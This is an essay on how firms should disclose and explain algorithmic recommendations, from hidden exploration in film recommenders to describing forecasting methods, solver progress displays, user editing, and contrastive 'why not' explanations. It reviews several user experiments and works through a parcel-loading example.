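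As for fairness, a learning system tends to explore most where it has the least data, so a new customer or an unusual address may get more than its share of trials. If the firm doesn't disclose which recommendations are trials, nobody outside it can notice the pattern or complain about it. Bird and colleagues consider these questions urgent because firms are trying out such systems in transport and healthcare, which many people depend on.

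The best objection to all this comes from a Petrie-Flom Center (2015) blog post on the "A/B illusion". People object when a company tests option A against option B without consent, but rarely object when it imposes A on everyone because a manager likes it. Yet A may be worse, and nobody consented to it either. This is a fair defence of experimenting but a poor one of hiding the experiment, because it only compares testing with not testing, and a firm can test and also tell people.

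Existing rules don't settle whether to tell users. In *Experiments and Consent*, the blogger jefftk (2019) observes that informed consent is the norm in medicine and academia, while most other fields neither require it nor customarily ask for it. Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?*, argue that the distinction research ethics draws in medicine between research and ordinary practice doesn't apply cleanly to data science. A route planner that explores is an example, because the same recommendation is used both to deliver parcels and to collect data.

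### Experiments with films

Most of the direct evidence on users' reactions comes from people choosing a film. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) studied how much hidden exploration people tolerate. More than 600 participants picked a film using a panel of five recommendations, and the researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of the five with random films.

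According to Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, a blog post about the study, one or two random films made no significant difference to how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. With more than two, the ratings fell significantly and people interacted much less with the panel. Since the system learns from those interactions, too much exploration is self-defeating.

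Participants in the film study who saw two random films in a panel of five still had three good ones to choose from, so the result doesn't show that every system can safely hide exploration in 40% of its recommendations. A dispatcher usually gets one route or one load, so an experiment takes up the whole recommendation. The closest equivalent in the film study is the panel of five random films, which participants disliked.

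In *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Kim (2021) compared hidden exploration with labelled exploration. Each participant chose a film twice, once with each of two screens, in random order and from a different set of films each time. On one screen, 40% of the films in the recommendation lists were random and unmarked. The other screen showed the random films in a separate panel headed "Random movies". Kim counted how often people opened a film's plot summary, added the film to a shortlist or made it their final choice, and analysed the results of 94 people.

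| | Random films hidden | Random films labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with random films | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Interactions with recommended films | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| "This recommender system can be trusted" (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 3.17 |
| "Overall, I am satisfied with this system" (0 to 4) | 3.01 | 3.30 |
| "I would watch the movie, when I have time" (0 to 4) | 3.60 | 3.65 |

The label seems to have helped the system as well as the users. People interacted with random films about 76% more often when they knew the films were random, and they didn't neglect the recommended ones. About 27% ended up choosing a random film, compared with 11% in the hidden version, which didn't label them. The differences in the first, third and fourth rows were statistically significant. Many of the hidden version's recommendations were random, and several people complained that they looked that way.

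It is hard to say how much of this was due to the label. The labelled screen also put the random films in a separate panel, which kept them out of the recommendations, and that alone could have made people more satisfied. If the panels were the same size, the labelled screen also showed more random films, half of the total instead of 40%. The wording may matter too, because "Random movies" is a friendly description that encourages browsing, and one participant praised it as a way to find something outside their usual genre. People might have responded less well to a label that said "We are showing you this film to collect data".

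Kim also excluded 23 of the original 117 participants, for reasons that included giving their final film a score of 2 or lower. These exclusions could therefore have removed people whom the random films had led to a bad choice. The remaining differences in trust and satisfaction are only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Kim compared the screens on 16 survey questions, and after a strict correction for that many comparisons, the only significant difference would be that people found the films more novel.

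One of the published statistics is also wrong. For a question about how varied the films were, Kim reports a t value of 1.36 and a p value of 0.017, but that t value would give a p value of about 0.18. The paper's means and standard deviations produce a t value of about 2.4, which matches the reported p value, so the 1.36 is probably a misprint. It doesn't affect the results on trust or interactions.

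The study is reasonable evidence that a label needn't discourage people from exploring when the stakes are low, but much weaker evidence that a label alone increases trust.

### Letting users control the exploration

If people differ in how much exploration they want, the firm could let them set the amount. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, built a film recommender with a switch that fills part of the list with unfamiliar kinds of film. The test used 300 simulated long-term users, with a language model choosing between two lists on their behalf. The share who preferred the exploratory list was 72.7% in the best of four set-ups, which is the paper's headline figure, and 60.8%, 48.3% and 37.7% in the others.

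The lists were also poor with the switch off. In every set-up, at most 3% of them contained a film that the person behind the simulated profile later rated highly, compared with at least 65% for a standard method. A preference between two such lists is weak evidence of whether people would give up a good recommendation for a trial. The language model saw the lists only as "Set A" and "Set B", so the test did not cover the label or the experience of being in control.

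*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) used records of real behaviour on a film site and a music site to look for the point at which more varied recommendations stopped improving the system's predictions of what people chose next. That point differed widely between users and came earlier for those with short histories. This is a reason to start new users with less exploration, or to let them turn it down, even though they are the users a learning system most needs to learn about. But the study compared existing recommendation methods on old data, so it couldn't show how users would react to a label identifying a recommendation as an experiment or a switch for reducing exploration.

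### From films to deliveries and medicine

The theory predicts that people will refuse a labelled trial, yet Kim's participants interacted more with the labelled films, probably mainly because they didn't have to give anything up. In the theory, a user who tries the new option loses the familiar one, whereas these participants could open a random film's plot summary and then go back to the recommendations. The system learned something from the click either way. Some participants also enjoyed the novelty, so a random film didn't look worse to them than a recommended one.

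People choosing a film can browse, but a van that takes route B this morning can't also take route A, and the system can get data on B only by sending the van. The film result therefore gives little reason to expect that dispatchers will welcome labelled trials.

But the theory also doesn't apply to many deliveries, like the daily one to the hospital, because the same user comes back. A dispatcher who will send a van to the same place tomorrow should accept a trial worth 0.4. The trial and the better-informed trip that follows are worth 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 on average, compared with 1.0 for using the usual road twice. The firm can therefore explain the trial in full and still give the dispatcher a good reason to accept it.

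In practice, one trip rarely shows how good a route is, and the dispatcher may need dozens before the benefit appears. A dispatcher whose manager counts each late arrival against them would also have a reason to refuse the trial. The manager's targets cause that problem, and hiding the trial would only leave the dispatcher to take the blame for any late arrivals it caused.

Medicine is closer to the theory's assumptions because a patient may receive a treatment only once, the harm may be permanent, and much of the benefit goes to later patients. Medical trials first motivated the mathematics of exploration, according to *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (2024). Adaptive trials, which change the chance of receiving each treatment as results come in, are particularly close to the learning systems described here.

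Yet people do join medical trials knowing that they are trials. Some have no good existing treatment, so the new one doesn't look worse to them. Others want to help future patients, a motive excluded by the theory's assumption that users care only about their own result. In a blinded trial, participants know how treatments are assigned but not which one they are getting, as the theory requires. Unlike the users in the theory, though, they have consented to this and can refuse without losing their usual care.

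Health app recommendations fall at both ends of this range. If an app suggests a new stretching exercise to see whether people finish it, the user can skip it and lose almost nothing, much as Kim's participants could ignore a random film. If the app suggests a different insulin dose as an experiment, the user needs to know it is an experiment before taking it, and a general statement in the terms of service that "we sometimes test new recommendations" isn't enough.

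A label is most useful when users can easily refuse, as they always could in the film study. For the hospital delivery, the screen could show two buttons under its description of the trial, "Try route B" and "Use route A today".

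## How people respond when told the method

A user who reads that a recommendation is a trial learns something about how good it may be. Descriptions of ordinary methods often give no such information, but they can still change how far people follow the advice. The clearest evidence comes from a team at the University of Cologne that gave participants identical advice and changed only the description of the method behind it.

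### A greedy rule in the classroom

Researchers in Cologne had built a tool that recommends which spare parts an equipment manufacturer should stock. The manufacturer decided to tell its planners how the algorithm worked, expecting them to follow its recommendations more closely. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues tested a similar explanation on 541 students in an operations management class (*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, 2021). Of 450 students who answered a survey, 95% said they would want to know the procedure behind an algorithm's advice.

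The task was the van problem with bicycle parts instead of parcels. A repair would need exactly one of 15 parts, each with a known weight and chance of being needed, and the students chose which parts to carry within a weight limit. They did this 15 times with different sets of parts, and each time an algorithm recommended a selection. The algorithm used the greedy value-per-kilo rule, with the chance of being needed in place of value. On these sets, the rule always found the best selection.

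Students who knew only that an algorithm had produced the advice adopted it in full 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had read an explanation of the greedy rule. The students who read the explanation also rated the algorithm's technical competence lower (5.3 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and thought it less reliable. A student who changed even one part counted as not following the advice, so some of the 7.6-point drop may reflect small adjustments.

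The advice was optimal, so no change could improve on it, but the students didn't know that, and it isn't obvious that they reasoned badly. An unexplained "algorithm" might be an exact solver, while a greedy rule can miss the best answer by a wide margin, so anyone who understood the explanation had some reason for extra doubt. The explanation didn't mention that the rule had found the best selection every time, which would have removed that doubt.

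### One forecast, three descriptions

Haubitz and colleagues recruited 509 people online for their preregistered main experiment. Participants saw a chart of a product's demand over ten periods and forecast the eleventh. After doing this for ten products, they saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. More accurate final forecasts earned them more money.

The researchers measured reliance by weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice:

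```
weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

First forecast 900, advice 1,000, final forecast 950:
(950 − 900) / (1,000 − 900) = 0.5, or 50%
```

One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. Another read that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods, and received the formula and an example. The third read that the algorithm was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many linked calculations, and received enough detail to reproduce its forecasts.

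| What participants read about the method | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Error of final forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "an algorithm" | 3.65 | 49% | 111 |
| A simple average | 6.36 | 36% | 135 |
| A neural network | 4.64 | 56% | 107 |

The errors are in units of demand, measured from each product's true average. The advice had an error of 66, so all three groups would have done better to follow it completely. The group that read about the average understood the method best, relied on it least and made the worst forecasts. The small difference in error between the neural network group and the group with no description could easily be due to chance.

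Averaging was the right method, though it may sound crude. The researchers had generated each product's demand as random variation around a fixed level. For a product with a level of 1,000, demand in a single period typically differed from that level by about 300. Averaging ten periods cancels out much of this variation, reducing the typical error to about 95 (300 divided by the square root of 10). The neural network, which the researchers had trained on 100,000 similar demand histories, gave the same forecasts as the average for these ten products.

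### Too simple, but not too complex

Haubitz and colleagues asked both groups that had read a description whether the algorithm's complexity suited the task. On their scale, 4 meant appropriate, lower numbers meant too simple and higher numbers too complex. The simple average scored 3.02 and the neural network 4.55.

Below 4, each step down in a person's rating of the method went with about 15 points less weight on the advice. Above 4, the rating made no significant difference. Once the analysis included these ratings, which of the two algorithms a person had read about made no significant difference either.

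Disappointed expectations could explain the pattern. Haubitz and colleagues cite a survey in which only 14% of people described an algorithm as a single formula or piece of logic. People who expect something more sophisticated may feel they could have worked out an average themselves, but they have less reason to think so when the method is hard to follow.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups because participants gave them after making their final forecasts. Some may have ignored the advice for another reason and then justified this by calling the method too simple.

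The claim about complex methods also became more modest. The working paper concluded that explaining a complex algorithm increases the use of its advice, although participants who read about the neural network didn't expect its recommendations to be more valuable than participants given no description did. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, draws on a set of experiments instead of one, and its abstract no longer includes that conclusion. It describes a "plateau curve", in which use of the advice rises until the method seems complex enough for the task and then levels off. A firm can therefore expect that describing a complex method won't reduce use of the advice, but it may not increase it either.

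### Reliance on the wrong grounds

People in the forecasting experiment responded to how sophisticated the method seemed, which was unrelated to the quality of the advice. The researchers suggest that managers should be cautious about making simple algorithms transparent, because this can reduce both reliance and accuracy.

That follows if the advice is good, as it always was in these experiments. If a firm's simple rule is poor, not disclosing it preserves reliance just as well, which harms users. When the value-per-kilo rule sends parcel A instead of B and C, a dispatcher who learns about the rule and becomes suspicious is responding correctly. Conversely, a badly trained neural network would fit much the same description as a good one, and nothing in the experiment suggests that people would have relied on it less. To find out whether a description improves calibration, researchers would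 have to test bad advice as well as good.

In Lee and See's terms, people understood the simple average better than any other description in the experiment, but they don't seem to have thought it could do the job.

### Explaining how and explaining why

A different kind of explanation may avoid the problem. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), had 609 people run a simulated bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. For 30 rounds, most of them could replace their own order with one from an AI system. The groups differed in what they learned about it:

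| What participants received with the recommendation | How often they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% |
| Why the system recommends what it does, and what it is capable of | 46.5% |
| How it works, step by step | 37.9% |
| Both explanations | 35.7% |
| Its running profit next to their own | 48.2% |

(The paper prints 39.9% for the step-by-step group, but the figures for that group's two halves and the reported p-values both point to 37.9%.)

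The drop for people who received both explanations is statistically clear, while the drop for the step-by-step explanation alone is less certain. Following the system throughout would have earned participants about 10% more on average, and only 52 of the 609 did better than it. Altintas and colleagues think that seeing the steps made people believe they could calculate a better order themselves. Explaining the reasoning behind the design did not cause a similar drop.

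The running profit looks like the best option in the table, but its lead over general information is too small to be significant. The researchers also recruited the running-profit group four months after the others.

MIT Sloan describes research that found something similar outside the laboratory. Employees who allocated stock often overruled an algorithm because they believed they understood it, and they made up stories to connect its inputs with its recommendations. When this algorithm and a less intelligible one performed about equally well, overruling the more intelligible one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

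Explaining the method can also increase reliance. *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025) asked people to predict sales using advice from a product manager and from a data scientist with a forecasting algorithm. People relied more on the algorithm when they were told more about how it worked, up to a point. One possible reason for the difference from Cologne is that these participants had to divide their reliance between the algorithm and the product manager, so a description could make the algorithm seem more credible than the manager. Pinzger's aim was to increase reliance, but an increase is beneficial only where the algorithm is accurate enough to justify it.

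Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports on two other experiments, in which 800 and 711 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Showing people how an AI model reached its predictions did not significantly change how much weight they gave those predictions. Learning whether the model's earlier predictions had been right had a larger effect, but neither kind of information improved people's own predictions by much. Dispatchers rarely find out whether earlier predictions about their loads were right.

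### Feeling informed without reading anything

Many products explain their method behind a link such as "How was this chosen?" Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that such a link may affect people who never open it. Participants felt they understood the algorithm better when they merely believed that an explanation was available. Ostinelli and colleagues attribute this illusion of understanding to a feeling of empowerment, and found that the illusion can lead to unjustified reliance.

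This is compatible with the Cologne result, though the two may look like opposites. People who have access to an explanation but haven't read it can imagine an impressive method, until they read that it is "the average of the last ten periods". If that is right, a firm with a simple method would get the most reliance by offering an explanation that nobody reads.

Disclosing the method through a link is risky because the link can reassure users equally whatever kind of result it accompanies. A dispatcher who sees "How was this chosen?" beneath a proven load on Monday and beneath the result of an unfinished search on Tuesday may feel equally well informed on both days. The statement that distinguishes the two results therefore belongs on the screen next to the recommendation, while a link can hold the details.

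### What a name can do

Some disclosures name the method without explaining it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested how much the name matters. In their first study, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten terms, including "computer program", "decision support system" and "artificial intelligence". They considered artificial intelligence more complex than an automated system, and more capable than a decision support system or a "sophisticated statistical model".

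Yet the terms made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led participants to take every term to mean "not a human".

In a second study, 622 people read about either a system that assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or one that evaluated call-centre staff. Some read about a human manager instead. Of the six terms for the system, "sophisticated statistical model" received the highest ratings for trust and fairness when the system evaluated staff, and the lowest when it assigned maintenance jobs. Choosing a term because it tested well in another setting would therefore be risky.

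These participants were judging imaginary systems, and had no advice to accept or reject. People's attitudes to a system can change without much change in their behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. A label identifying it as AI did not significantly change how they saw it. More explicit warnings about its flattery made it seem less objective, but had only a limited effect on how far its advice influenced them. A firm that tests its disclosure with a questionnaire could therefore conclude that a warning works when it has little effect on what users do.

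The advice itself can also matter more than its label. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, and could tell the two apart by their communication style even without labels. A recommended van load has no such stylistic clues, so the dispatcher depends more on the disclosure.

### "Optimal" and "heuristic" remain untested

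No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same plan when it is labelled "proven optimal" and when it is labelled "found by a heuristic". The evidence on averages and neural networks doesn't settle this, because "optimal", unlike "neural network", is a claim about quality. The word "optimal" would probably increase reliance. That would be appropriate for the choice of parcels, but it might also discourage the dispatcher from checking the weight limit.

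The effect of the word "heuristic" is harder to predict. People who don't know the word may think it sounds technical, and so may not rely on the method less for being simple. The plain description, "it loads the parcels with the highest value per kilo first", is close to what the Cologne students read. Dispatchers might therefore rely more on the same recommended load when a firm describes the method in jargon than when it uses words they understand, but that doesn't justify using jargon.

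Exact methods can also sound too simple. "The program tried every combination" describes about the least sophisticated method there is, but it is also the most conclusive, so a dispatcher who judged methods by their sophistication would discount the best evidence available.

The closest study, *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), compared solutions instead of labels. People looked at pairs of equally optimal solutions to a packing problem and tended to find the one that matched a greedy rule easier to interpret. So people may prefer a plan that looks as if a simple rule produced it, yet discount the advice when they learn that a simple rule did. When several loads tie for the highest value, the program could show the one that is easiest to follow.

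### Pairing the method with its quality

People infer a system's quality from its method when they have no better information, so the disclosure should state the quality directly. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of disclosing quality. Participants could make decisions themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Showing each system's accuracy improved their choice of system enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but didn't change how often they delegated.

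That is much closer to calibrated reliance than a general rise or fall in use would be. But even participants who saw all the relevant information about the systems' quality delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision.

For the bicycle parts, the disclosure could have read: "A simple rule chose these parts. A separate check found that no other selection within the weight limit is more likely to include the one you need." The student would still learn that the rule is simple, but without having to guess what that means for the result. If nobody has run such a check, the disclosure must omit the second sentence, and it is then appropriate for the student to rely on the recommendation somewhat less.

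No one can prove in advance that a forecast will be right, so the disclosure has to explain why the method suits the task: "This forecast is the average of the last ten weeks. Sales of this product vary around a steady level, and for that pattern an average is the most accurate method." The firm should first check that sales are steady. This explanation also helps the user decide when to depart from the advice. A shop manager who knows that a competitor closed yesterday can see that sales are about to rise and that the average will be too low.

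Nobody appears to have tested this exact wording, but the bread shop experiment is a reason to keep it short. Participants who received both the reasons and the full steps followed the advice least, so adding a reason to a long technical account may not help. A phrase is enough to name the method, and anyone who wants the calculation can open the link.

The firm should also report test results when it describes a sophisticated method, even though such a description is less likely to put people off. A dispatcher who is told "A neural network chose this load" may assume that the load is good. The firm should add, for example, "On 200 past mornings, its loads were worth an average of 6% less than the best possible loads."

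## Showing the search and letting users test the answer

If the software states how good a load is, the dispatcher still has to take the firm's word for it. The software could instead display the search as it runs, or let the dispatcher try to find a better answer. Liu and colleagues, at Monash University, tested each design in a separate experiment. Displaying the search made people trust a poor solver almost as much as a good one, while letting them change the answer helped them tell good solvers from poor ones.

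### Watching the search improve

In both experiments, participants judged plans for a company that sends electricians to customers. Each visit took a fixed time and had to happen within a set period, and every electrician started and finished at a depot. The aim was to minimise the total distance driven. The hardest problems had 15 customers and four electricians.

The 28 participants in the first experiment rated a good solver and a poor one, each with and without a progress display. Half counted as experts, meaning they knew something about optimisation or had come across this kind of routing problem before. The researchers simulated both solvers to control the quality of the plans. They had run real software on each problem for up to 30 minutes. The good solver returned the best plan from that run, and the poor solver returned one 30% worse.

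The display showed each improved plan on a map, next to a line that fell with the total distance. This followed Lee and See's recommendation that designers reveal intermediate results in a form operators can understand.

| Participants (of 28) who... | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the poor solver more than the good one | 5 | 13 |
| Rated the poor solver's plans at least as highly as the good one's | 2 | 6 |

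The display significantly raised trust in the poor solver but not in the good one, perhaps because ratings of the good solver were already high. It also made people feel they understood both solvers better. Expertise gave little protection. Only one of the five people in the first column of the top row was an expert, but six of the 13 in the second column were.

Together, the two rows imply that at least seven of the 13 people who trusted the poor solver more had rated its plans lower than the good solver's. The display seems to have persuaded them that the solver worked well despite what they thought of its plans. One participant said that the falling line "convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly".

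### What a falling line leaves out

The line falls no matter how bad the solver is, because the software adds a point only when it finds a better plan. It shows how much the search has improved on its first plan, but not how far it still is from the best possible one.

Local search on the van shows how misleading this can be. The line rises here because the aim is to maximise value. Starting from an empty van, the search adds parcel A and gets stuck, so the line climbs from 0 to 36. Starting from parcel C, it adds B, and the line climbs from 24 to 49. The first search looks more impressive because it starts lower and climbs further, but it ends with the worse load.

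A line that levels off is no clearer, since the search may have reached the best plan or may have run out of ideas.

In pilot tests, Liu and colleagues noticed that people quickly judged a solver by the slope of its line, so they adjusted the vertical axis to make all the lines fall by a similar amount. This sensibly stopped an irrelevant feature from driving the ratings, but it also means that the results apply to a chart on which every search looked about equally successful. On a chart with a fixed scale, a poor solver that started from a terrible plan could look better than a good one.

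Adding a second line for the lower bound would show users how far a plan could be from the shortest possible one. Suppose the good solver's plan is 100 km long, the poor solver's is 130 km, and the software has proved that no plan can be shorter than 90 km. The good plan is then at most 10 km too long, and the poor one at most 40 km. If the solver keeps raising the bound as it works, the two lines move closer together, and when they meet, the plan is proven to be the shortest possible.

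The bound has to be reasonably tight for this to help. If the software could prove only that no plan is shorter than 40 km, both plans would look bad, and a user might reject the good one. The axis also needs a fixed scale, or a designer could make any gap look small. Liu and colleagues didn't test a chart with a bound, so we don't know how well people would read one.

Without a bound, it's better to leave the progress chart off the dispatcher's screen. An engineer may still want it, because a line still falling steeply when time ran out is a reason to try a longer run.

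### Trying to beat the answer

The second experiment had 30 participants in three groups of ten, and half were again experts. It included a third solver, whose plans were 15% worse than the good solver's. One group could only look at the plans. Another could move a customer to a different place in the order or to a different electrician and immediately see the new total distance. The last group could also press a button to re-optimise one electrician's route.

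The button ran a small exact solver. An electrician can visit four customers in only 24 orders, so the solver could check every order. When it found no shorter route, the button turned grey. The user could then tell that reordering this electrician's visits would not help, but not whether some customers should be assigned to a different electrician.

People who could only look at the plans recognised the poor solver but couldn't reliably tell the medium one from the good one. Five of those ten trusted the medium solver more than the good one, compared with none of the ten who had the button. Both groups that could edit gave the good solver significantly higher trust ratings than the medium one.

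The group with the button also trusted the good solver more than the looking-only group did, and the medium solver less. Calibration requires both kinds of change, whereas the progress display had only raised trust, and had done so for the wrong solver.

The table shows how many of each solver's six plans participants managed to improve. The figures for the medium and poor solvers are averages.

| Solver | Editing with the button | Editing by hand only |
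|---|---|---|
| Good | One improvement in the whole group | None |
| Medium (15% worse) | 3 of 6 | 2.4 of 6 |
| Poor (30% worse) | 5 of 6 | 3.6 of 6 |

The only improvement to a good plan shortened it by 3.8%, although the real software had searched for up to 30 minutes. The "good" plans were therefore the best the software had found, but had not been proven optimal.

Finding an improvement proves that a plan wasn't the best, but the plan may be worse than the improvement suggests. With the button, people shortened the poor solver's plans by 10.5% on average. That would reduce a 130 km plan to about 116 km, still longer than the good solver's 100 km plan.

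Failing to find an improvement is weaker evidence. Even with the button, people failed to improve about half of the medium solver's plans, and they failed in 59 of 60 attempts with the good solver's plans. If a user initially thinks a solver is equally likely to be good or medium, a single failure makes it only about twice as likely to be the good one as the medium one. Six failures in a row would make it about 58 times as likely, if each attempt is independent. Participants could try six plans before rating a solver, which may be why their ratings were so accurate, but a dispatcher who tests only one plan learns much less.

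Editing also has the same weakness as local search. A dispatcher who starts from parcel A and tries one small change at a time would naturally conclude that A is the best choice. The dispatcher is unlikely to think of the better combination among 90 parcels.

One participant drew the right conclusion about a solver whose plans had held up in testing: "I trust it more even though there might still exist better solutions."

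Editing also takes time. Participants had up to five minutes for each problem, and the non-experts spent significantly longer on their evaluations when they could edit. A dispatcher with six vans to send out can't spend that long on every load. It may work better to have dispatchers test a batch of past plans when the firm introduces the software and again after each major update.

### How far the Monash results go

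The evidence for editing is promising but thin, with only ten people in each group. The button's effects on trust in the good and medium solvers only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040 and p = 0.048), and the researchers also analysed several other ratings. The direct comparison between editing by hand and only looking wasn't significant for any of the three solvers, so the evidence is stronger for the button than for editing in general.

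Liu and colleagues measured trust with questionnaires. Participants didn't have to send out an electrician and lost nothing by trusting a bad plan, so the results don't show whether their reliance on the solvers would have matched their ratings.

The simulated solvers were also unusually consistent. Each was always good, medium or poor by the same margin, but a real solver may be excellent with 15 customers and poor with 150. Users who tested such a solver on small problems, where editing is easiest, could come to trust it too much on large ones.

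Finally, the plans had one objective that everyone understood, a shorter total distance, so participants could see immediately whether a change had helped. Many real plans have several objectives, such as distance, punctuality and a fair division of work, and a change can improve one while harming another.

*ParetoChat* (2026) presents a chat interface for problems of this kind. In one session, a user repeatedly asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. The system translated the requests into weighted sums, which combine several objectives into one score, so its plans didn't necessarily have the smallest delay. One request produced the same plan as the request before it. A user could easily conclude from this that no plan had a shorter delay, even though the system hadn't searched for the plan with the shortest delay.

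### Asking "why not my alternative?"

Dispatchers often have a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?", which can save the dispatcher from searching by hand. Suppose the program recommends B and C, worth 49 together, and a fourth parcel, D, weighs 5 kg and, like C, is worth 24.

| Question | Situation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why not A and B? | Impossible | "Together they weigh 11 kg, and the limit is 10 kg." |
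| Why not A? | Possible but worse | "Nothing else fits with A, so the load would be worth 13 less." |
| Why not B and D? | Equally good | "That load is worth the same. You can send it instead." |

The first answer can also expose a wrong weight limit, because it states the limit that the program used.

*Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to produce such answers for mixed-integer programs, a large class of problems that includes loading the van. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to write the answer and takes its main example from a university.

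A program has planned a student's six semesters, starting in autumn, to suit a career in software engineering. It has put Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. The student asks, "Why is Programming Fundamentals not planned at semester 4?" The method then goes through these steps:

1. It turns the question into a rule: Programming Fundamentals must be in semester 4.
2. It adds this rule to the university's rules, and also requires the new plan to be at least as good as the recommended one.
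3. A solver checks whether any plan can satisfy all of these rules. If one can, the student's alternative is just as good.
4. If no plan can, the solver picks out a set of rules that clash, chosen so that dropping any one of them would end the clash.
5. The program turns each of those rules into a short sentence and links the rules that involve the same decisions. The researchers call the result a graph of reasons.
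6. In the 2026 version, a language model turns the graph into a paragraph.

The rules do clash if the student takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, which is a spring semester. Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming both require Fundamentals first and run only in spring, so the student couldn't take either until semester 6. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, requires one of those two courses first, and runs only in autumn. No autumn semester is left after semester 6, so the student couldn't finish the degree.

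The requirement to be "at least as good" is not part of this clash, so the program can show the student that the alternative is impossible, not just worse. If the clash had included that requirement, the alternative would have been allowed but less suitable for the student's chosen career.

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out how much worse an alternative is because research on explanation suggests that people prefer reasons to numbers. But a dispatcher with a good reason to send A may accept a loss of 1 and not a loss of 13, so the answer should include both the reason and the amount.

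### When the explanation invents a reason

When the student asks about semester 3 instead, the solver finds no clash, because moving Programming Fundamentals there breaks no rules and makes the plan no worse. The method therefore reports that the alternative is equally good. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same question with only the plan and the course data, the language model wrongly answered that the move would violate the prerequisites of other courses. A student would have had little reason to doubt that answer. The researchers ran their experiments in March 2025, and newer models may well get this case right.

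Explanations can also go wrong without a language model. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) studied a program that schedules satellite images, comparing explanations based on the solver's own rules with those from a simpler program that only inspected the finished schedule. For two of the seven image requests that were impossible to fulfil, the simpler program listed both full storage and a missing ground-station contact as causes, although the full storage alone would have blocked the request. An operator who believed this explanation might have paid for an extra contact that made no difference.

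Three other requests each had two obstacles, one for each type of satellite that could have taken the image. The simpler program listed only one obstacle for each request. Removing either would have been enough, so users still got a remedy that worked, but they weren't shown another that might have been cheaper. Khan designed this single small test to bring out such errors, so the rates may not carry over to other schedules.

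### What the researchers measured

None of these three papers tested its explanations on users. The 2025 paper by Lera-Leri and colleagues measured computing time. On 1,440 project-scheduling problems, the median time to find the clashing rules was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. Some auction problems were much slower, and one medium-sized type averaged about nine minutes per explanation, which is probably too long for a dispatcher to wait.

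The 2026 paper measured what share of the clashing rules the language model's text mentioned. With the linked graph, GPT-4o mentioned 84% of them for degree plans and 85% for project schedules. With the same rules as an unlinked list, it mentioned 64% and 69%. The model had the solver's findings in both cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how well it would do without them, nor does it count false statements.

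Even the better version left out about one reason in six. Leaving out a reason can break the argument, because every rule in the set is necessary for the clash. The fixed sentences from step 5 include every reason, so a firm could show those and let the user open the language model's paragraph as a more readable version. That paragraph might not be much easier to read, however. The paragraphs about degree plans scored almost 21 on a standard index that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to test the explanations on students.

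*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) showed people pairs of contrastive explanations for a meeting schedule and asked which was easier to understand. People tended to find the shorter ones easier, but the study didn't measure whether the explanations helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones.

### Using these tools with heuristics and learning systems

Editing suits heuristics particularly well, because the software only has to check the new plan against the rules and calculate its value, however the original plan was produced. A firm can also automate part of the testing. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) built a tool that checks whether moving a job to another worker, or swapping two jobs, would improve a schedule. It works on any schedule, including one a manager has changed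 by hand.

Leigh and colleagues tested the tool with 28 employees of Terranova, a software company that helped develop it. The employees solved problems faster and more accurately with the tool than with conventional manual methods. The study tested the tool as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A schedule can pass all the tool's checks without being the best, because the tool tries only small changes.

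"Why not?" questions can work for heuristics if the solver compares the alternative with the recommended load instead of a proven optimum. Suppose a heuristic recommends A, worth 36, and the dispatcher asks, "Why not take B?" The solver looks for a load that includes B and is worth at least 36. It finds B and C, worth 49, which shows that the heuristic made a mistake. The answer should then be "There is a better load with B. Send B and C." On a large problem the solver may run out of time, and the answer should then be "The program couldn't find out in time", not a reason for preferring A.

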